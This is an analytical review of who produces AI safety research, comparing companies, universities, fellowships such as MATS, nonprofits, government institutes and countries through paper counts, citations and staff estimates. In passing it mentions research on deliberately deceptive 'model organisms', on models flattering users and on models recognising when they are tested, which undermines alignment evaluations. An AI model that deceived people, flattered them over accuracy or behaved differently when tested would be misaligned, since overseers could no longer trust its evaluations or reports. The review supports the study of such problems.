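Companies have reasons to avoid research on model organisms, which are models deliberately built with flaws such as deception. Building a deceptive model may alarm the public, strengthen the case for regulation and create evidence that the company knew its products could be unsafe, which a court could later use against it. Companies also lack a strong reason to prevent accidents caused by several companies' systems acting together, because no single developer would clearly be to blame. Research to stop systems from seeking power could make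 them less valuable, since an agent that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently.

Interpretability fits this account less well. It was the second-largest category, but customers hardly notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it helps with hiring, and that a company that understands its models better than its competitors do would find it easier to comply with rules requiring explanations. They also concede that the number of papers may simply reflect Anthropic's history and values, which their account leaves out.

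A company may also have reasons to publish little of its research on a topic. Papers on making models robust could help attackers, and those on making models honest could help competitors. The count of ten robustness papers may therefore understate how much research companies do on the topic.

Later data allow only a rough check on the forecasts, because the conference count covers all researchers, not just those at companies. It includes five papers on model organisms, which is consistent with slow progress, and nine on control, which doesn't show much of an increase. It also includes 45 on multi-agent safety, so researchers outside the companies, at least, have taken up that subject. Anthropic has posted further work on model organisms and on detecting lies on its alignment blog. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might continue working on model organisms despite apparent incentives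 against it, because its researchers pioneered them.

### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "robustness" and "fairness", which selected about half of the papers, and then had a language model reject those that weren't really about safety. After they divided credit among authors, the results were:

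| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety papers | 255 | 438 |
| Safety's share | 17% | 12% |
| Citations to generative AI papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per generative AI paper | 78 | 22 |

The "All Generative AI" row in the paper's appendix, which lists 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers, leaves out the safety papers. Using those figures as totals would overstate safety's share, at 20% for companies and 14% for universities. The totals in the table above add the safety papers back and match those in the paper's main text.

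These companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their published generative AI research to safety than the universities did. The universities published more safety papers in total, but Google DeepMind published more than any single university.

#### Citations

The companies' lead in citations is much bigger. Google DeepMind's generative AI papers have more citations than those of the four most-cited universities combined. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, while the highest university average is 30, at the University of Washington. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

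Some of this lead comes from what the companies choose to release. A university's total includes everything its researchers post, even doctoral students' first papers. OpenAI's 64 papers over more than five years are a small selection. A company that publishes only its most important results will have a high average number of citations per paper. Selective publishing doesn't explain the lead in total citations, though, because leaving out minor papers can't raise a total.

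Published output may also be shrinking. Strauss and colleagues found that it generally fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities don't have that reason to hold back papers, so part of the fall may come from gaps in recent data.

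#### Alignment, testing and what lies beyond them

The companies' safety papers are concentrated in two of the eight categories that Strauss and colleagues used: alignment, and testing and evaluation. Most of this research deals with models before they are released. Research on ethics and bias comes mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues think this leaves out the most important evidence, which is how people use AI systems and what happens to them. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas of risk. The ratios below are calculated from their counts.

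| Area | Company papers | University papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
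| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |

The eight areas cover only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Only four papers in the dataset deal with moderation and filtering, although nearly every public chatbot depends on them. No paper covers addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, despite a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

A commercial explanation fits this pattern fairly well. Companies come closest to matching universities on accuracy, where mistakes annoy paying customers, and are furthest behind on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers. But some of these numbers are tiny. For example, two more company papers on copyright would put companies ahead of universities on that topic.

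The low totals also have other causes. A keyword search misses papers that use different words. The count also excludes system cards, the documents that companies release with a new model, and these often report tests for persuasion or misuse. Universities have no product to protect, but they hardly do better, at 6%. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15% to 35% of papers on testing deal substantively with systems in use, and the share is about the same for companies and universities. Lack of data is a good explanation for the universities' neglect, but it doesn't explain the companies' neglect, because they have the data.

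### The laboratories' own publication pages

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The author had a language model estimate from each title alone whether the subject was safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. He concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023.

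The data don't fully support that conclusion. OpenAI's posts span 2016 to 2025 and Anthropic's 2021 to 2025, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so misreading a handful of titles could noticeably change the trend, and playful titles are easy to misread. Anthropic also publishes much of its safety research on its separate alignment blog, which the count left out. If more of that research moved there over time, the share on the main site would fall even if Anthropic was doing as much safety research as before.

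DeepMind's index has the opposite problem, because it includes much scientific work that has little to do with chatbots and that the company has no commercial reason to hide. This work raises the total, so safety's share looks small beside that of a company that only builds language models.

Arb Research's review for 2025 gives a different ranking again, with 21 selected outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. The compilers chose what to include, so these counts reflect what informed readers found worth listing. That may be closer to what people mean when they call Anthropic the leader.

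### The dispute over corporate influence

Strauss and colleagues worry that a few companies now steer safety research towards problems that suit their business. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) similarly found that most AI firms do little or no research on "responsible AI", meaning the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and that the research they do is narrow in range.

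The apparent conflict with the finding that safety makes up a larger share of research at companies than at universities comes mostly from different definitions. Strauss and colleagues count alignment and testing, where companies are strong, while the responsible AI study covers ethics and society, where they are weak. The responsible AI study also dates from 2024, before most of the growth in safety research at the main conferences.

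Companies don't publish the most papers. Maganur and Kejriwal found that universities still produce the most AI preprints. The data from Strauss and colleagues include more than twice as many university papers as company papers, although they write that corporations carry out the vast majority of AI research. Most of the safety papers in the conference count have no link to a company laboratory.

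The case for corporate influence therefore rests on citations, and is reasonable. A student choosing a topic will probably read the famous papers first, and many of those come from three companies. Company staff also mentor some of these students. Still, a citation doesn't show who had the idea. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that academics often work out the basic concepts that companies then refine. Everyone who studies a popular chatbot, including its critics, will also cite the paper on how it was trained.

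#### Selective publication

Selective publication is harder to establish, because a gap in the literature doesn't show whether a company studied the topic. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cites safety researchers its author knows at DeepMind, who say it is getting harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand and comes from an unstated number of people, but it agrees with the *Financial Times* report.

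Companies also sometimes publish unflattering results, which is evidence against a general policy of silence. Anthropic's researchers published work showing that training on human feedback can reward flattery over accuracy, an awkward finding for a company that relies on such training. Microsoft published what it learned from attacking 100 generative AI products. Outsiders don't know how many other unflattering results companies have left unpublished.

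#### The case for company research

Companies have the models, the staff and the computing power. They can test a model months before anyone else has access to it, and examine its weights and training data as well as its answers. They also need the results. They can put a technique that works into a product used by millions, whereas developers may never see an academic paper on the same problem.

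This argument is strong where a company suffers from its own failures. It is weaker for the risks in the lower half of the IAPS table, where the company would suffer only part of the harm from an accident or would prefer not to have the evidence. It also doesn't show that companies are good judges of their own work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may design safety tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests helps only partly, because a tester who wants more business has a reason to be lenient, as some financial auditors have been. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations no matter how much work companies do on them, even though there are already many papers on the subject.

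Outsiders can do some safety research without company access. Delaney and colleagues consider universities well suited to interpretability, since progress in that field doesn't require the largest models and the results make good papers. But to study harms that appear only when people use a product, outsiders need the companies' records. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. Companies that shared data in good faith would get some legal protection, much as banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

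Such a scheme would probably help most with topics where university researchers already outnumber company researchers, such as misinformation and medicine. It would help less with research on models that a company uses only internally, because those produce no public record of use. It also wouldn't require anyone to publish a finished study.

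## Nonprofits, fellowships and government institutes

About 600 (26%) of the roughly 2,300 safety papers in the 2026 conference count have a verified link to a safety organisation, fellowship programme or funder on the researchers' list. That list includes companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have 232 credits between them, so at least 368 of the 600 papers are linked only to other entries on the list.

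MATS, a fellowship programme, ranks first by primary attribution with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Of the three, only MATS began as a safety organisation. Mila works on AI in general, and some of its papers were counted because the classifier applied a looser standard to organisations that aren't companies.

About 5% of the safety papers (120) credit Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Eight credit the Future of Life Institute.

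These figures probably understate what philanthropists pay for. METR has announced funding through The Audacious Project, for example, but a METR employee would normally list METR on a paper and might not mention its donors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports researchers without requiring them to acknowledge it. If the researchers searched only for "Open Philanthropy", they may also have missed some recent papers that use the funder's new name.

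### How a fellowship gets the credit

In early 2025, MATS supported about 80 fellows with around 40 mentors during a ten-week research phase. If a Berkeley doctoral student in the program writes a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind, the two might list their usual affiliations, with the student as lead author, and mention MATS only in the acknowledgements.

| Rule | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | MATS |
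|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting by affiliation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conference count, primary attribution | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total for MATS therefore isn't comparable with DeepMind's. An acknowledgement can be enough for a paper to count toward a fellowship's total, but a paper counts toward a company's total only if the company's own authors led it. The 48 papers measure how much research came through MATS, not how much its staff wrote.

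MATS arguably deserves some credit, because it influences which projects happen. For the early 2025 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, far more than MATS took. MATS also deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research and made more room for evaluations, oversight and control. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* adds that each fellow gets 12,000 (presumably dollars) to spend on computing, and that some have used much of it to build datasets.

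Counting papers by affiliation leaves out MATS, but crediting MATS alone would leave out the mentor, who may have supplied the research question, and the university, which may have trained the student.

The conference count also misses some of what fellows produce. According to MATS, its summer 2024 programme produced a study of manipulation and deception by language models trained on user feedback. The study was accepted at NeurIPS workshops, but the count covers only the main conferences. The count would include a paper on AI safety via debate that fellows contributed to, which won a best paper award at ICML 2024. One fellow later co-founded Decode Research, an interpretability nonprofit whose papers won't necessarily mention MATS.

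### A smaller share of a larger field

At the conferences, the number of safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder grew 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, from five to 150, while the number without a link grew about 200-fold, from four to 804.

Riedel and Deibel's bibliography of research on the safety of "transformative" AI provides an earlier baseline. It aimed for near-complete coverage of papers from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on the subject, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and university centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. As in the conference count, a paper could qualify through an author's affiliation or an acknowledgment of funding.

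| Corpus | Year | Safety papers | Linked to a listed organisation or funder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers | 2019 | 92 | 73 | 79% |
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers | 2020 | 82 | 50 | 61% |
| Conference count | 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Conference count | 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 (calculated) | about 34% |
| Conference count | 2026, without NeurIPS | 954 | 150 | 16% |

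Riedel and Deibel's shares are probably too high, because they searched much less thoroughly for papers from outside the 17 organisations. Their 2020 figures are also uncertain, because they couldn't explain the fall from 73 papers to 50, which affected all the largest contributors, and they warned that recent papers were harder to find. The conference share for 2019 depends on so few papers that it would have been a third if two of the five had lacked a link.

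The fall is still too large to be chance variation in a small sample. The researchers couldn't retrieve the text of 45 safety papers from 2026, but even if every one of those had a link, the share would be only 20%. An outdated list of safety organisations could explain more of the fall, because new organisations appear every year and a paper from one that isn't on the list looks the same as a paper from an ordinary university.

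The researchers say that safety organisations publish more every year. That is clearly true over the whole period but less certain for the latest year. If neither 2024 nor 2025 had more than 150 linked papers, then about 145 (70%) of the 206 safety papers from 2020 to 2023 must have been linked. It seems more likely that 2025 had over 150, since its total includes NeurIPS and 2026's doesn't yet.

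### Has the field spread, or has the label widened?

The share may have fallen because researchers at ordinary universities and companies have taken up problems that a few dedicated groups used to study almost alone. Or it may have fallen because the term "AI safety" now covers more kinds of work. For example, researchers who have moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots may call their work safety because reviewers and readers recognise the term.

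Funders would draw different conclusions from the two readings. The conference-count paper argues that efforts to help the field should now concentrate on making research better and more relevant, not only on adding papers and people. That makes sense if many capable newcomers are already working on the central problems, but if most are doing something else under the same name, those problems may still need more people.

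The researchers used the same rubric for every year, so they didn't loosen their definition, but a change in how authors write abstracts could still have raised the total.

The totals by subject fit the wider label fairly well. Alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards account for 1,240 of the 2,328 safety papers, and all four are useful to any company with a public chatbot. Control, model organisms, and scheming and deception, which matter mainly to people worried about a model's intentions, account for 48. But these totals don't separate linked papers from unlinked ones, so they can't show what the newcomers are studying.

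Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer weaker evidence that the field may be widening. They found that the language of safety papers has become more like that of the average ethics paper over time, but they also suggest that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

The conference data could support a better test, because they include a score for how central safety is to each paper. If the label has widened, the average score of unlinked papers should have fallen over the years and now be well below that of linked papers. If the field has spread, the two groups should score about the same. Someone would also need to check a sample by hand, without seeing the authors' names, because a language model assigned the scores from abstracts.

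Authors' earlier work could also show whether a group has changed its interests or only its vocabulary. Citations could show whether newcomers build on the work of safety organisations, and the researchers list a citation study as possible future work.

A stricter definition is possible but hard to apply fairly. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that would probably have been written without concern about transformative AI. In a comment on their post, a researcher objected that they had included AugMix, a 2019 robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors, but not a well-known paper on degraded images from the same year, which had the same first author and four times as many citations. He thought that judging papers by motivation could favour organisations with a reputation for safety. Riedel agreed, and said he would rather drop the borderline DeepMind papers than add all similar work from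 elsewhere.

The objection also applies to the falling share. If a judge identifies safety research partly by the author's employer, they will find that safety organisations write most of it. This may explain some of the high share in Riedel and Deibel's data. The conference count avoids the problem at its first step, where a language model classified papers without seeing affiliations.

Both things have probably happened. The number of safety papers without a link rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026, which is too big an increase for a change in vocabulary alone to explain. But the subject totals give little reason to think that work on the problems safety organisations worry about most has grown nearly as fast.

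### Research that isn't a paper

Paper counts understate the output of safety nonprofits, which publish much of their work in other forms. METR's work includes a dataset of AI behaviours that threaten the integrity of tests (MALT), a platform for running tests on AI agents (Hawk), and an analysis of what twelve companies' safety policies have in common. It has also commented on proposed US reporting rules for developers of advanced models.

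METR publishes some of its research only as web posts, or as web posts first. In August 2025, it published two research updates within a week. One reported that AI-written code often passes automatic tests but isn't ready to use, because of problems such as poor formatting or missing tests. The other argued that a model's written reasoning can be very informative even when it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

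METR publishes less polished work in its *Notes*, separately from its main research, but an entry can still report a substantial experiment. In one, researchers used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on control, posts often on its blog. Its *Sitemap* (2025) lists posts on how well models do mathematics without writing out their reasoning, on designing test settings for control research, and on why a Claude model's ability to recognise tests undermines evaluations of its alignment. In a later post, Redwood argued that Google DeepMind's safety reports for its Gemini 4 models don't show that the risk of losing control of the models is low. A post like that could affect how a company tests its next model, but a count of papers would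 not include it.

| Output | Example | Conference count | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-conference paper | The ICML 2024 paper on debate | Included | Usually included |
| Workshop paper | The MATS study of manipulation | Left out | Included if indexed |
| Web post | METR's research updates | Left out | Usually left out |
| Dataset or software | MALT, Hawk | Left out | Only through an article about it |
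| Policy analysis | METR's comparison of company policies | Left out | Usually left out |

Adding every post to the totals would cause a different problem, because a typical post contains less research than a typical paper and some posts only announce a paper. Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical papers in 2019 and 82 in 2020, but with web content included, their total rose from 125 to 161. They put little weight on the rise because they had collected posts haphazardly. Nearly half of the 358 web items in their database came from three online forums.

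Some organisations have hardly any papers to count. By 2020, MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, and its only papers from that year in the database had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. AI Impacts put most of its research on a blog and a wiki, and Riedel and Deibel included only the featured articles. A ranking by number of papers would place both organisations near the bottom, regardless of the quality of their work.

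### Government institutes

Government institutes are hard to find in any of the counts. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes research. It also maintains Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR built Hawk on. Inspect may be among the institute's most widely used products, but a paper count would include articles about Inspect and not the software itself.

The trackers also put the institute in different categories. ETO would class it as government if its software finds the right entry in the ROR register. Papers might give the institute's current name, its earlier name (the AI Safety Institute) or its parent department's name, so they could end up under several entries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh group it with companies and nonprofits as a safety laboratory. The conference researchers look for safety organisations of every kind and don't publish a separate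 total for governments.

Other official bodies publish even less that would count as safety research in a tracker. The European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation mostly work on rules, guidance and standards. ETO's definition leaves out most policy papers, so much of what these bodies write wouldn't qualify even if it appeared in a journal.

### Staff numbers as a check

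Counting people avoids some of these problems. In September 2025, an analyst listed 70 organisations working on technical safety and estimated that those still active had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. Another 45 organisations, with 489 staff, worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. In 2022, the same analyst estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

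| Organisation | Estimated technical safety staff |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| MATS | 20 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 10 |

By this measure, the British institute is the largest technical safety organisation on the list, and it has another 25 people on the non-technical list. METR is about the same size as Google DeepMind's safety staff. Neither the institute nor METR is in the top three by primary attribution in the conference count, which fits the idea that counting papers understates organisations that mainly do testing.

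Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ 14% of the 620 people (85), but they could appear on as many as 39% of the 600 linked conference papers (232). This difference could arise because they often join projects that others lead, or because their staff are undercounted. The count of 15 people at OpenAI seems low.

Staff growth also suggests that most of the new papers come from outside these organisations. Their technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Even if these organisations had written all 48 papers in 2022, twice as many staff publishing at the same rate would have written only about 100 in 2025.

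The individual numbers are rough. The analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff from their websites. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of CHAI commented that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that Chinese groups were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps only a quarter of its work should count.

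The CHAI researcher's main objection was that the total counts people at organisations known for safety and misses many academics who work on safety without using the label. The conference count suggests he is right, at least about papers, since more than four-fifths of the safety papers in 2026 have no recorded link to such an organisation.

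## Comparing countries

In ETO's current data, American organisations contributed to 21% of the world's safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and Chinese organisations contributed to 12%. No other country exceeded 5%. The American share was 40% in ETO's first edition, and only part of the fall since then can reflect a change in the research.

### The current rankings

The table combines ETO's ranking of countries by number of safety articles with its ranking by number of top-cited ones. The last column is calculated from the two.

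| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | World share | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited | Proportion top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
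| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 13.0 | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 39.8 | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 50.9 | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 32.0 | outside top ten | | |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 25.5 | 100 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | 26.9 | outside top ten | | |
| Singapore | outside top ten | | | | 165 | 3% | at least 17.7% |
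| South Korea | outside top ten | | | | 99 | 2% | at least 10.6% |

The credits of the ten countries with the most articles add up to 56% of the world total. Some of the remaining articles came from other countries, and ETO has no country on record for the rest.

The United States leads China by almost the same margin in both rankings, with 1.7 times as many safety articles and 1.8 times as many top-cited ones. About 14% of each country's articles are top-cited, a measure that adjusts for an article's age, so the American lead in top-cited articles comes from publishing more articles. American articles average more citations, but China's are newer on average because its output has grown much faster, so they have had less time to be cited.

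Australia has the highest known proportion of top-cited articles, and Singapore may match it. Singapore ranks below Japan in number of articles, so its 165 top-cited articles are out of at most 931.

India published almost 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, an increase of 1,481%. If growth was steady, its annual output rose from about 65 articles to about 1,000, enough to pass both Germany and Britain in 2024. But only 4.3% of India's safety articles are top-cited, less than half the rate for safety research as a whole.

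### Why the American share fell

ETO has published three editions of these figures. In the first two it also gave a combined share for Europe.

| Period | US share | China share | Europe share | US share of top-cited | China share of top-cited | Ratio of US to Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 2.5 |
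| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | | 30% | 16% | 1.7 |

Rounding can't explain the change in the ratio. The lowest ratios consistent with ETO's rounded shares are 3.2 for the first edition and 2.4 for the second.

Each edition dropped its oldest year and added a newer one. This changes a country's share only if its output grows at a different rate from everyone else's. In the current data, American output grew by about 11% a year and Chinese output by about 36%, so the ratio of American to Chinese output fell by a factor of about 1.23 each year. If both countries had grown at those rates since 2017, the current data would give ratios of roughly 2.6 for the first period, 2.1 for the second and 1.7 for the third. Faster growth in China therefore explains a little more than half of the fall from 3.3.

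Some of the rest must come from changes in the data, because the number of American articles fell. In the second edition, roughly 13,500 articles had American authors, 30% of about 45,000. ETO then replaced 2018 with 2024, when Americans published more, so the American total should have risen to about 14,900. Instead it fell to 11,829, a fifth less than expected. China's total was only 8% less than expected by the same calculation.

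The revision of ETO's corpus may have deleted some American articles, lost the affiliations of others or corrected false affiliations. The published totals don't show which of these changes mattered most, but together they seem to have affected the American total more than the Chinese one.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, looks different because the world total jumped from 30,000 to 45,000 articles. American articles rose from about 12,000 to 13,500, close to what growth of 11% a year would produce. Based on ETO's shares, the United States, China and Europe together gained about 5,700 articles, so at least 9,300 of the increase came from elsewhere or had no recorded country.

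Other countries could not have written that many, since India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have only 5,930 credits for 2019–2024. Many of the added articles probably had no recorded country, which would have lowered every country's share. China's share could stay at 12% because its output was growing fast enough to offset this.

Missing affiliations explain the figures for top-cited articles less well. Top-cited articles usually have more complete records, so missing affiliations should have lowered the American share of them by less than the overall share, but both shares fell by about a quarter.

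ETO's comment on the second edition says that American authors of top-cited articles had "dropped a couple percentage points" relative to European ones and that the difference might mean nothing. But its published figures had gone from 58% to 44% for the United States and from 15% to 17% for Europe. ETO may have recalculated the older figures before comparing them, in which case most of that fall also came from changes in the data.

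Evidence from AI research in general suggests that some of China's gain is real. AI News, citing Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The same report ranks China first in both number of AI publications and share of citations. These figures don't depend on ETO's revision, but they don't measure safety research separately.

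The American lead in safety research has therefore narrowed, but by less than the three ratios suggest. American researchers' output on safety grew by two-thirds over the latest period, and the ratios do not mean that their share has halved.

The current edition is a better guide to the trend than a comparison between editions, because ETO presumably applied the same methods to all six years. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, Americans contributed to about 1,500 safety articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while the Chinese total rose from about 460 to 2,100. The ratio of American to Chinese articles would then have fallen from 3.3 to 1.2, and at the same growth rates China would have overtaken the United States in 2025. This estimate assumes that ETO's records are equally complete for both countries in every year, and missing affiliations in recent records could easily reverse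 such a small lead.

### How much each country specialises in safety

China produces far more AI research than the United States, so its total for safety reveals little about how much attention its researchers give the subject. A specialisation index corrects for this. It divides a country's share of safety articles by its share of all AI articles:

*I* = (*s*/*S*) / (*a*/*A*)

Here *s* and *a* are the numbers of safety articles and AI articles from the country, and *S* and *A* are the world totals. The formula can also be written as (*s*/*a*)/(*S*/*A*), which is safety's share of the country's AI research divided by safety's share of the world's. A value above 1 means that safety makes up more of the country's AI research than of the world's.

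The ratio of current shares is 1.5 for the United States (21%/14%) and about 0.5 for China (12%/25%). The table covers the nine countries in ETO's main rankings for both safety and AI.

| Country | Safety's share of its AI articles | Specialisation index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Canada | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 1.0 |
| France | 2.9% | 0.9 |
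| Italy | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Japan | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 1.2% | 0.4 |

South Korea ranks seventh for AI but isn't among the top ten for safety, so its index can't be higher than about 0.6.

Germany specialises in safety more than Britain does, possibly because ETO's broad definition of safety research includes a good deal of engineering research.

#### Comparing the index over time

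ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that American organisations contributed to 18% of all AI articles in 2017–2022 and Chinese organisations to 25%. This gives an index of 2.2 for the United States (40%/18%) and 0.5 for China (12%/25%). American specialisation therefore appears to have fallen by about a third, while China's has barely changed.

Unlike a plain share, the index is not distorted if ETO's data miss the same fraction of a country's safety articles as of its other AI articles. A general loss of American affiliations would therefore not change the American index. Either safety research grew faster elsewhere, or the changes to the data affected American safety articles more than other American AI articles.

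Both probably happened. Safety made up about 5.6% of American AI research in the first edition (12,000 of 216,000 articles) and makes up 4.5% in the current one. Yet the current data show American safety research growing faster than American AI research overall, which should have raised the share. ETO's revision therefore evidently removed a larger proportion of American safety articles than of other American AI articles. Growth elsewhere must also have contributed, since safety's share of Chinese AI research more than doubled between 2019 and 2024.

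#### What can distort it

A country's share of safety research and its share of all AI research should come from the same corpus. In an analysis published by the research database Dimensions, Hélène Draux of Digital Science found that the United States had 30% of peer-reviewed papers in core AI subfields from 2014 to 2023 and China had 18%, almost the reverse of ETO's order. Dividing ETO's current safety shares by these figures would give both countries an index of 0.7, and the United States would no longer appear to specialise in safety. The change would come entirely from mixing two definitions of AI research and two periods.

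Wrongly flagged articles tend to pull every country's index towards 1. On ETO's validation set, about 27% of flagged articles weren't about safety. If that rate held for all 56,000, about 15,000 would be wrong. Spreading these errors across countries in proportion to their AI research gives an extreme case:

| Country | Flagged as safety | Wrongly flagged (hypothetical) | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
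| United States | 11,829 | about 2,200 | about 9,700 |
| China | 6,772 | about 3,800 | about 3,000 |
| India | 2,327 | about 1,500 | about 800 |

The United States would then have more than three times as many genuine safety articles as China, and China's index would fall to about 0.3. The real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a classifier is more likely to mislabel an article on a related subject, such as the accuracy of image recognition, than one on forecasting electricity demand. Still, the example shows that the American lead could be larger than it is in ETO's totals, even though the trend favours China.

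A country can also have a low index and still contribute a lot of safety research. For its index to reach 1, China would have needed about 14,000 safety articles, more than the United States published. According to ETO, Chinese researchers focus more than Americans on robotics and especially computer vision, which lowers China's index without reducing its safety research.

### Chinese research outside ETO's count

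ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, but it may include a Chinese-language article that has an English title and abstract. It therefore misses less Chinese research than the phrase "English-language research" suggests.

To match the American total, China would need about 5,000 Chinese-language safety articles, three-quarters as many as it already has in English. It seems unlikely to have that many on frontier research, because researchers who want an international audience write for English-language conferences. That many is more plausible for applied research on reliability or content security, parts of which ETO's broad definition would include. The effect on China's index is harder to predict, because counting these articles would also raise its AI total. The index would rise only if safety were more common in them than in China's English-language articles.

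#### Concordia AI's count

For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI looked for frontier papers with a substantial Chinese contribution. It kept only work on large models or on AI models for scientific research because it wanted a clearly defined set that it could be confident about. It accepted that this would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models.

The spring 2024 edition found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from an average of six a month in the seven months before that, for a total of about 130 papers in 13 months. Assuming steady growth, China's total in ETO's data would be about 1,600 for 2023 alone, more than ten times Concordia AI's yearly rate. Most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research evidently falls outside the frontier topics Concordia AI covers.

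Concordia AI collected no papers from other countries, so the increase from six papers to 15 doesn't show whether China's share of frontier safety research was rising. Safety papers were also increasing overall, nearly quadrupling at the three main machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2024.

Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's count, and research on interpreting frontier models was scarce. Concordia AI attributes the scarcity partly to its exclusion of small models, which much interpretability research uses. The conference count has no size limit, and interpretability is its largest subject. Comparing the two counts would therefore make Chinese researchers look less interested in interpretability than they may be.

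#### The 11 key groups

Concordia AI also identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of the papers. Its analysts noted the last two or three people listed on each paper, whom they call "anchor" authors because senior researchers who guide a project usually appear at the end. A group qualified if at least one member was an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers.

The previous edition, from October 2023, listed 13 groups under a looser standard. The analysts removed five that had published too little since 2023, merged two at Tsinghua whose relevant work had the same leader, and added four. The number of key groups therefore fell, even though the number of papers rose.

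Most of the 11 are at universities, and most are in Beijing or Shanghai. ChinaTalk reports that Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. This is a far larger share than any single organisation has in ETO's worldwide data, though a small national field is likely to be more concentrated than a broad international one.

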